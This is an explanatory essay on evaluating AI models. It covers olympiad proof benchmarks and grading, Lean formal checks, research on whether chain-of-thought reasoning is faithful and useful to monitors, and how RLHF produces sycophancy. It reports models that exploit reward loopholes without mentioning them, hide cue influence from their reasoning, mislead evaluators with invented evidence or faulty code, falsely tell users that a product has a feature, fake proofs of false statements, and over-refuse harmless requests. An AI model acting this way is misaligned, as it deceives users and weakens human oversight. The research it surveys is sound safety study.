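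Results improved quickly. In July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025). Three former medallists marked the proofs, though OpenAI ran the test itself. By May 2026, the best score on the new USAMO was 98.2 per cent, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics. The paper puts the best 2025 USAMO score by a model released before the contest at just under 5 per cent, but Petrov and colleagues give about 25 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they list as available by then.

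In another MathArena test, BrokenArXiv, researchers change a statement from a recent paper to make it false, then ask the model to prove it. The model passes if it answers that the statement is false or that it can't prove it.

| Model | USAMO 2026 score | False statements handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 16.2% |
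| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs but gave supposed proofs of more than 60 per cent of the false statements it was asked to prove. Asking for a proof implies that the statement is true, which may have encouraged this. Even so, the model's high olympiad score is no reason to accept its proofs without checking them.

### How well people and models mark proofs

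Marking by experts is slow, and experts don't always agree. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 flawed solutions by inserting subtle errors into correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. Two experts gave the same mark out of 7 in 58 per cent of cases and were within one point in 85 per cent.

The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of seven points counts 49 times as much as a difference of one. The experts' kappa was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. With only 48 solutions, chance may explain some of the gap between the experts and the best models that had a marking scheme. The drop without these aids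 matters more for research, where nobody has a reference solution.

The 2025 study found much larger errors. As a grader, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts gave them 0.9. It gave QwQ 23.8 points, compared with 1.2 from the experts, and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 18.4, compared with 12.6. An evaluator relying on o3-mini would have wrongly ranked QwQ above DeepSeek-R1.

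Newer graders can do far better. On USAMO 2026, GPT-5.4 gave three models totals within one percentage point of their scores after human review. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was less accurate, giving 66.1 per cent instead of 47.0 to Claude Opus 4.6. *Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that automated marking is accurate, but its reviewers were checking existing marks, which may have made them more likely to agree. Its graders also marked ordinary attempts, whose errors may be easier to spot than errors planted to be subtle. Together, the two studies support using a good model grader with a marking scheme and human review, but not relying on such a grader to approve a new theorem.

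### What a formal checker settles

A formal proof checker avoids disagreement between markers. In Lean, a widely used checker, the author writes the theorem and the proof in a programming language. The computer checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results already proved. The author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" or by adding an axiom, so an evaluator has to forbid both.

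Writing proofs in Lean is a separate skill, so a low score on a Lean test may reflect difficulty with Lean as well as with the mathematics. In May 2026, the best models proved only 7 of 41 research-level statements in MathArena's Lean test, where a single problem can require thousands of lines of code.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, after giving it about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 cases don't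 give an error rate, since independent experts had not yet checked most of the manuscripts.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of OpenAI's mathematical results to be right or repairable, but worries about the proofs that haven't been checked in Lean. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without those problems, outsiders can judge individual proofs but not how reliably the model produces correct ones.

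When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a fault in the checker. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the intended one. Suppose an author wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but forgets to require that the two numbers be prime. Lean will accept an easy proof that writes each even number as 1 plus the number before it, such as 10 = 1 + 9, but this doesn't solve the original problem. A person can often catch such a mistake by reading the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

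The Lean proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. Astra's Lean proof used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and passed the check even though the written proof was wrong.

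They found similar mismatches in the proof OpenAI announced in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. One lemma in the paper states a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean theorem uses five, so it proves less. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. These mismatches probably arise because the model's translation counts as successful once Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, whether or not that proof follows the paper.

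Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean check is therefore strong evidence for the theorem, if the formal statement is right, but much weaker evidence that the paper's steps are sound.

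### Does step marking punish good intuition?

Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas but gave few proofs, and later mathematicians showed that most of the formulas were right. A grader who strictly scored the written steps would have given him almost no credit. The objection to such grading is that it confuses the ability to find truths with the ability to write out arguments for them.

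The objection is strongest where answers are easy to check. If a model gets 97 of 100 new problems right, that is good evidence that it will get similar problems right, whatever its written reasoning looks like.

A new method with sound steps deserves full marks under this standard, so a marker is wrong to reject it for not matching the reference solution. Petrov and colleagues had their judges award points to approaches outside the marking scheme. Formal checkers apply the same rules to familiar and new methods, but they can reject a good argument over a small mistake.

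A model's record of right answers is less useful for judging its proof of a new theorem, because there is no answer key and the theorem may be unlike anything in the record, so the main evidence is the argument itself. OpenAI has announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, has a firm mathematical basis, but it has not released the proof. Outsiders cannot check the steps, so they have little reason yet to accept the result.

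Even a published argument may be of little use if nobody can follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one expert says a paper in the October release was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. A Lean proof could assure him that the theorem is true, but he would still need an explanation to use its ideas in his own work.

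Evaluators can give intuition some credit without treating it as proof if they mark the answer and the argument separately and let a model label a claim as a conjecture. They can also distinguish a false proof from an admission of failure. OpenAI's olympiad model gave no answer to the sixth problem in 2025 and scored 0. A confident but worthless proof might have scored the same, but the reader would have had to check a false argument.

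## Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

A proof can pass every check without showing how the model found it. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Faithfulness depends on what caused the answer, so a grader who reads only the steps can't confirm it.

### Sound, convincing, useful or faithful

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation is sound, because each step is right and the steps lead to 95, but it isn't faithful, because the model didn't get its answer that way. In the pens problem,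 Model A's reasoning was unsound because it included the false step 40 ÷ 6 = 7, but it was faithful if that step led the model to answer 7.

In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, meaning how convincing readers find it. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense measures only its plausibility. They can't see inside the model, so they may well prefer a fluent but false explanation to a clumsy but accurate one.

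Even an incomplete explanation can be useful to a monitor, a person or program that reads a model's reasoning to catch unwanted behaviour. If the reasoning refers to a leaked answer key, the monitor has found something important even if the reasoning doesn't explain how the key affected the answer.

Researchers can seldom trace a large model's computation as they did for the addition, so most tests of faithfulness change something and check whether the text and the answer respond as they should.

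### Planting a cue

In the best-known test, the evaluator asks each question with and without a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model's answer switches to A when the cue is there, the cue presumably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should include the cue as a reason for the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* says they built sets of similar cases that differed in a biasing feature, and that this feature affected the models' answers but the models didn't mention it in their reasoning. In one version, the right answer to every solved example in the prompt was A. On 13 reasoning tasks, such features lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the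 bias.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Training on right answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. The researchers also trained models in environments with a loophole that gave a high score for bad work. The models learned to use the loophole, but in most of these environments they almost never mentioned it.

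Some answers switch by chance, and Chen and colleagues correct for this. Suppose a question has four options and the cue points to one that the model didn't choose before. The model's answer moves to the cued option in 20 of 100 cases, and to one of the other two in 6. That is about 3 per option by chance, so about 17 of the 20 switches to the cued option were due to the cue. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 10 of those 20 cases, the corrected rate is 10/17, or 59 per cent, instead of 50.

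Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a cue. In 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models tended to answer yes to both, with a different justification each time, which suggests that a leaning towards "yes" came before the reasons. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

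These figures are compatible with the much higher ones from planted cues. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a cue had changed the answer, so their rates measure how often a model leaves out an influence that was there. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their question pairs, most of which gave the model no reason to rationalise, so their lower rates measure how often this kind of unfaithfulness appeared across the whole set.

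### Cues in emails, and answers that leave them out

Agents get much of their information from emails and files rather than from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested whether the source of information affects what the reasoning mentions. Each scenario includes a two-sided issue, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue about which side the user favours. The same wording appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as a set of emails, from which the model must infer them.

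They measured how often the answer took the user's side (the cue-following rate, CFR) and how often the reasoning behind such an answer stated a decision to tailor it (the verbalized commitment rate, VCR). The share of answers that follow the cue without stating the decision is then

unverbalized adoption = CFR × (1 − VCR)

For example, if half of the answers follow the cue and 40 per cent of those don't state the decision, unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Unverbalized adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

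Some of these silent cases may be coincidences. Every scenario appears with cues for both sides, so a model that took the same side whatever the cue would match it half the time, and the pooled cue-following rates were only 43 to 58 per cent. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model took no firm side without a cue, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. If cues in tool results have less influence, more of the matches there will be accidental, and faithful reasoning would have no influence to mention in those cases.

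Reasoning models also produce two texts, the thinking and the final answer, and a user may see only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where one of 12 open models had chosen the wrong option the cue pointed to, and searched both texts for words connected with the cue. The words appeared only in the thinking in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained them, although 93 per cent of its thinking texts did.

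The keywords include "consistent", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning that ignores the cue. The 55.4 per cent figure may therefore be too high, but that would hardly explain why GPT-OSS's answers never contained these keywords. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed most signs of the cue's influence.

### Changing the reasoning

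An evaluator can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning off partway or inserted a mistake into it, then had the model answer. If the model gives the same answer after one step as after five, the last four steps apparently did not affect the answer.

On three of eight multiple-choice tasks, answers with and without the reasoning differed less than 10 per cent of the time, but on a set of algebra problems they differed more than 60 per cent. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the model used the text's meaning rather than its exact phrasing.

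Ye, Loffgren and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step of a model's reasoning at a time and measure how far its confidence in its answer drops. A drop from 0.90 to 0.50 means the step mattered, while a drop to only 0.88 means it had little effect. They report that steps have less and less influence after about 70 to 85 per cent of the reasoning.

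These tests measure how much the answer depends on the text, which is related to faithfulness but not the same. A model that can compute 7 × 8 without written steps will give 56 even if the evaluator deletes its working, yet the working may describe its computation correctly. A model may also correct an inserted mistake, in which case the answer stays the same because the model did use the text. An answer can also depend on text that isn't faithful, since writing more tokens gives the network more computation, whatever the tokens mean.

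Lanham and colleagues reported that, in one family of models, a version with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than smaller and larger versions did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* tested other families and found the same pattern under some conditions. But after the researchers corrected for models' preferences for certain answer options, the measure of dependence correlated strongly with accuracy. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, it has poor discriminant validity, because a measure of faithfulness shouldn't mostly rank models by accuracy.

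### Predicting the next answer

If an explanation gives a model's real reasons, it should help a reader predict what the model will do when the question changes. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as its reason. A reader would then expect it to approve the same application with a higher income. If the model still rejects it, the explanation was misleading or incomplete.

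To measure this, an evaluator compares predictions made with and without the explanation. If a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without it and 80 per cent with it, the gain is 10 points, and the explanation has removed a third of the predictor's errors:

(0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.33

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that every main model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11 to 36.5 per cent of the errors. Very weak models gave less helpful explanations, but beyond a modest level of capability, larger models didn't consistently give more helpful ones.

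This test is close to what users want, because they read an explanation partly to learn what the model will do next. It also doesn't require looking inside the network. But the gain in prediction is averaged over many questions, so an explanation can raise it while leaving out an important influence. Even for the best models, the explanations left about two-thirds of wrong predictions uncorrected.

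Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn the test into a training method. One version works as follows:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, and the same question without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the first version and predicts the answer to the second.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to say openly that the cue influenced it, until the simulator predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
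4. Training makes the faithful reasoning more probable and the unfaithful reasoning less probable.

The model may go on deferring to professors, as long as its reasoning says so. It must also not claim an influence that wasn't there, so Hase and Potts score the simulator as a detector of cue influence, using the geometric mean of two rates:

G = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

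A detector that flags everything scores √(1 × 0) = 0, while one that catches 90 per cent of the positive cases and clears 80 per cent of the negative ones scores about 0.85. Training raised the score for cues by 35 points, but improved predictions for more general changes, such as replacing "most" with "least" in a question, by only about 2 points.

The improvement also failed to carry over to cues that point away from an option rather than toward one. A model that had learned to report its reasons accurately should have reported both kinds. This suggests that the training mainly taught the model to report when a cue had swayed it toward an option, which would still be useful for monitoring that kind of influence.

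### How good are the tests?

A faithfulness test needs a scoring rule of its own, because someone has to decide whether a text counts as mentioning the cue. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 texts, all from cases in which a model had changed its answer to match the cue. Keyword matching counted 74.4 per cent as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models, which judged the texts that the keywords had missed, raised this to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to judge whether the cue served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7 per cent. The gap depended heavily on the cue:

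| Cue | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The code that grades the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the two methods gave the same verdict on 56.5 per cent of texts. Given how often each said "faithful", they would have agreed on 53.7 per cent by chance, so

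kappa = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

which is barely better than chance. The choice of method also affected the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 models under the panel and seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

In a typical disputed text, the model writes that a professor suggested B, then that its own careful analysis also leads to B. Keyword matching classifies the text as faithful because it mentions the professor. Claude classifies it as unfaithful because it presents the professor's view as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible, and they are if the question is only whether the text mentions the cue. But in these cases the model had changed its answer to match the cue, so its claim of independent analysis is probably false. Claude's reading is closer to what faithfulness means if a faithful text must report what caused the answer,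 though without human labels nobody knows how often Claude applied that reading correctly.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the absence of cue words doesn't by itself prove a text unfaithful. They recommend adding tests that corrupt the reasoning or trace its effect on the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence about a cue's effect.

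The cue test also works only when models use the cues. According to *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used cues much less often than earlier models, which made the assessments less informative. The post argues that the tests still mostly work. But if a model follows a cue in only 3 per cent of runs, its score is based only on those runs, which may be unusual in other ways.

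The best way to check a faithfulness metric is to test it on cases where the right verdict is known, as Yoav Gur-Arieh, Ana Marasović and Mor Geva (2026) do. Researchers can create such cases by editing a model's parameters. Suppose an edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then answers that the tower is in Italy. "The tower is in Rome, and Rome is in Italy" is a faithful explanation. "The tower is in Milan, and Milan is in Italy" leads to the same answer but isn't what the model relied on. Both explanations are false and both fit the answer, so a metric that scores them the same isn't measuring faithfulness.

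An evaluator may also want to know whether one particular text is faithful, which is harder than estimating an average. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this purpose, *FaithCoT-Bench*, and compared eleven detection methods. They found that unfaithful reasoning was harder to detect on questions that depend on specialised knowledge and in more advanced models, which are also the cases where readers most need help.

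### Is unfaithful reasoning worthless as evidence?

Many researchers treat written reasoning as an explanation without testing whether it explains the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), by Fazl Barez and colleagues, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 (63 per cent) did so.

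A strong argument against using a model's written reasoning to explain its answer is that the text is evidence of the model's reasons only if the model would have written something different had its reasons been different. In the cue experiments, models often wrote ordinary-looking reasoning whether or not a cue determined the answer. If a reader can't tell the two cases apart, the text is not evidence of which one occurred.

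A model's written reasoning is strong evidence of an influence it reports, but an omission is only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose a cue decides 200 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the reasoning gives the cue as a reason in 39 per cent of those cases and in 1 per cent of the others. The reasoning then names the cue 86 times, and 78 of those reports are true, so a reader who sees one can be about 91 per cent sure that the cue decided the answer. When the reasoning doesn't name the cue, the probability that the cue decided the answer falls only from 20 to about 13 per cent. Readers go wrong mainly when they treat an omission as proof that nothing improper affected the answer.

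People's accounts of their own reasons have similar faults. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent picked the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using general ideas about what counts as a sensible reason, as an outside observer might. *AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful* remarks in passing that humans, too, generate false narratives.

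The comparison shows that unfaithful self-reports can still be useful, since courts and doctors rely on people's accounts. But they also check those accounts against other evidence and have long experience of when people tend to be wrong. We can't safely assume that models fail in the same situations. The timing also differs, because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a chain of thought comes before the final answer and can help produce it.

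That difference is central to METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work the model can't do without writing it down, and expects it to be most informative when the model needs it. The cues in the earlier experiments needed almost no reasoning. A LessWrong commenter makes a similar objection to Chen and colleagues' paper, arguing that a model can take in such an easy hint without writing anything, so the hint's absence from the chain of thought reveals little about longer reasoning.

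METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts without help. To each problem it added one of 131 clues to the answer, some of which took several steps to work out. For each clue, it estimated how often the model could find the answer without writing any reasoning. METR classed a clue as trivial if this figure was at least 99 per cent, and as requiring written reasoning if it was at most 1 per cent. The three clues that METR copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial for every model.

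METR also used two definitions of faithfulness. In one example, the clue is that the answer equals 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. This reasoning is unfaithful under the strict definition because it doesn't acknowledge the clue, but faithful under the relaxed one because it includes every major step. The models were unreliable under the strict definition even on hard clues, but under the relaxed one METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs whose clues required written reasoning.

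A separate detector, which was given the reasoning but not the clue, flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue. It also wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the other runs, which matters when clue use is rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs used a clue, the detector would flag about 48 runs, and only about 10 of those would have used one. It could still be a good way to choose runs for a person to check.

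The experiment has limits. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time. Using a clue is also only a stand-in for the behaviour that worries developers. The results still show that unfaithful text can be useful, since the detector worked almost as well on trivial clues, where strict faithfulness was often low.

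How much a reader should trust the written reasoning depends on what they want to know. An applicant's name can sway a loan recommendation without any written step, so reasoning that never mentions the name is poor evidence that the model ignored it. The lender can test this by changing the name and comparing the recommendations. Written reasoning is better evidence about a long calculation, because a model that can't do the calculation without writing has to leave some trace of it in the text.

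Newer models need a written chain of thought for fewer tasks. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, record that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could. METR's results, from models released in 2025, may therefore apply to a smaller share of what Astra does. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it says the reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful thinking from an automated audit, and the scores have been improving in its more powerful models.

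None of the three developers reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Davies and Bearman recommend one because each test detects a different failure. For instance, cue tests can reveal reasons made up afterwards, while altering the reasoning can reveal text that the answer doesn't depend on. Developers now rely largely on private evaluations that differ between companies, so their scores can't be compared directly. Outsiders can't repeat the tests without the raw reasoning, which Davies and Bearman want developers to share with qualified third parties.

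## Answers shaped to please a rater

Most people who rate a model's answers see only the final text. They usually have no answer key and often have only a minute or two to decide. When developers train a model on these ratings, they reward correct answers and anything else that makes a hurried rater approve.

Alignment heuristics are response habits that post-training rewards because raters like them. The phrase is not a settled technical term. Researchers mostly study the habits one at a time, under names such as sycophancy, length bias and over-refusal. Here are six, with invented examples:

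| Habit | Example |
|---|---|
| Agreeing | A user says that bats are blind, and the model replies that this is a good point. |
| Hedging | Asked how many days a leap year has, the model writes "usually around 366, though sources may vary". |
| Refusing | Asked how to kill a frozen computer program, the model declines to help with killing. |
| Elaborating | Asked for the capital of Peru, the model adds three paragraphs on the history of Lima. |
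| Formatting | Asked whether to take an umbrella, the model writes a heading, a bulleted list and a summary in bold. |
| Sounding sure | The model gives the wrong date for a treaty without any sign of doubt. |

Each habit is right in some settings. A model should agree with a user who is correct, and it should hedge about an uncertain diagnosis, as a careful doctor would. The habits threaten validity when they change a score without changing the property the evaluator wanted to measure.

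### How a rater's taste becomes a model's habit

Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model, replacing the part that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. They then fit it to pairs of chosen and rejected answers by reducing the average of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ is the function from Rule 4. The loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it is 2 points lower.

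Correctness doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the reward only if raters tend to choose the correct answer, which they can't do reliably when they don't know which one it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, agreeable or wordy. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

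Suppose that raters who can't tell which of two answers is right pick the longer one 70 per cent of the time. As in the pens example, this gives the preferred answer a reward about 0.85 points higher. If the starting model writes the long kind of answer with probability p, and the reward gap is g, an idealised version of the training changes the probability to

p′ = p·e^(βg) / (p·e^(βg) + 1 − p)

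where β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. With p = 0.5 and g = 0.85, the model writes the long answer 70 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 93 per cent at β = 3. Training can therefore turn a moderate preference among raters into a nearly constant habit. If the starting model writes long answers only 1 per cent of the time, the figure at β = 3 is about 11 per cent.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Training makes a habit more common exactly when answers with the habit have a higher average of e^(βr) under the starting model than answers without it. At low pressure, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups.

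The same condition can make a habit rarer even when raters usually prefer it. Suppose an agreeing answer beats a correcting one with probability 0.6 in nine pairs out of ten, but with probability 0.01 in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so gentle training would reduce agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how reward models score agreeing with the user against correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 responses of each kind per question. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more answers, the chosen answer agreed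 with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

These results support the explanation but also limit it, because the reward favoured correcting the user on most of the questions. The responses were also written under instructions to agree with the user or correct them, so they may differ from what a model would write without those instructions.

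### Evaluators whom training misled

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes a model better or only more convincing. They used two tasks with checkable answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for the problem (an average of 34).

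The researchers used reinforcement learning to train small models, with 7 billion parameters, and compared each with its version from before that training. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one fitted to judgements on that task and one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check a program with about two simple tests of their own.

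Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version had produced the answer. Approval rose in every setup, while correctness barely changed:

| Setup | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
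|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so its rise can't come from one version making more mistakes.

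The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of them, depending on the setup, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. As a further check, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

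The models' wrong answers were harder to catch after training. In the reading task, the models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong option. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the evaluator's own tests. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's more readable attempt passed 58.3 per cent but failed the first test the evaluator tried.

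The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because the reward was designed to imitate how people check code. The Chatbot Arena result is better evidence about ordinary training. Both results come from small 2023 models and evaluators who had little time. Giving evaluators more time would probably help, but Wen and colleagues point out that public votes often come from anonymous users who spend about a minute.

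*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect. A shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8B sometimes had private information about whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. After training for user satisfaction, the assistant claimed more often that the product had the feature. Such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent of cases where it had no information, and from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent of cases where its information showed that the feature was missing.

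The assistant's accuracy also rose from 87.5 to 97.8 per cent on products that had the feature, so an evaluator who tested only those products would have recorded an improvement. But with the three kinds of case weighted equally, the share of claims that matched the assistant's information fell from about 71 to 44 per cent.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly stopped reporting the truth, rather than lost track of it. They estimated what the model "believed" from the probability of its first token, and first tokens can be a poor guide to a chat model's answers. Their finding that the model's claims changed doesn't depend on that estimate.

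### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the most studied of these habits. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the data used to fit reward models. They had a language model label the features of paired answers, such as whether each was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, so the two preferences conflict when a user is wrong.

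*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this account. It examined three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and considered whether the user's claim was sound. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A test that treats all agreement as a fault would therefore penalise some good answers.

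Many tests instead look for a change of mind. The model answers a question, the user objects, and the evaluator records sycophancy if the model gives way. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) questions that reading and relates conformity to how uncertain the model was. A calculation shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose that, when a question has two possible answers, users name the right one 70 per cent of the time. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.55 should switch when a user names the other, because the user's answer now has a probability of

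(0.45 × 0.7) / (0.45 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 0.3) ≈ 0.66

A model that initially gave its answer a probability of 0.95 should keep it, since the probability of the user's answer would rise to only 0.11. An evaluator who counts every switch to the user's answer as sycophancy groups reasonable changes of mind with failures. In many tests, however, the user gives no reason and is always wrong, so a model that often switches will lose accuracy, whatever causes it to switch.

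The measured rate of sycophancy also depends on how users phrase their prompts. In the experiments in *SWAY* (2026), models agreed more with users who made statements than with users who asked questions, and more still with users who wrote in the first person. A single percentage for a model's sycophancy therefore describes its behaviour under one kind of phrasing.

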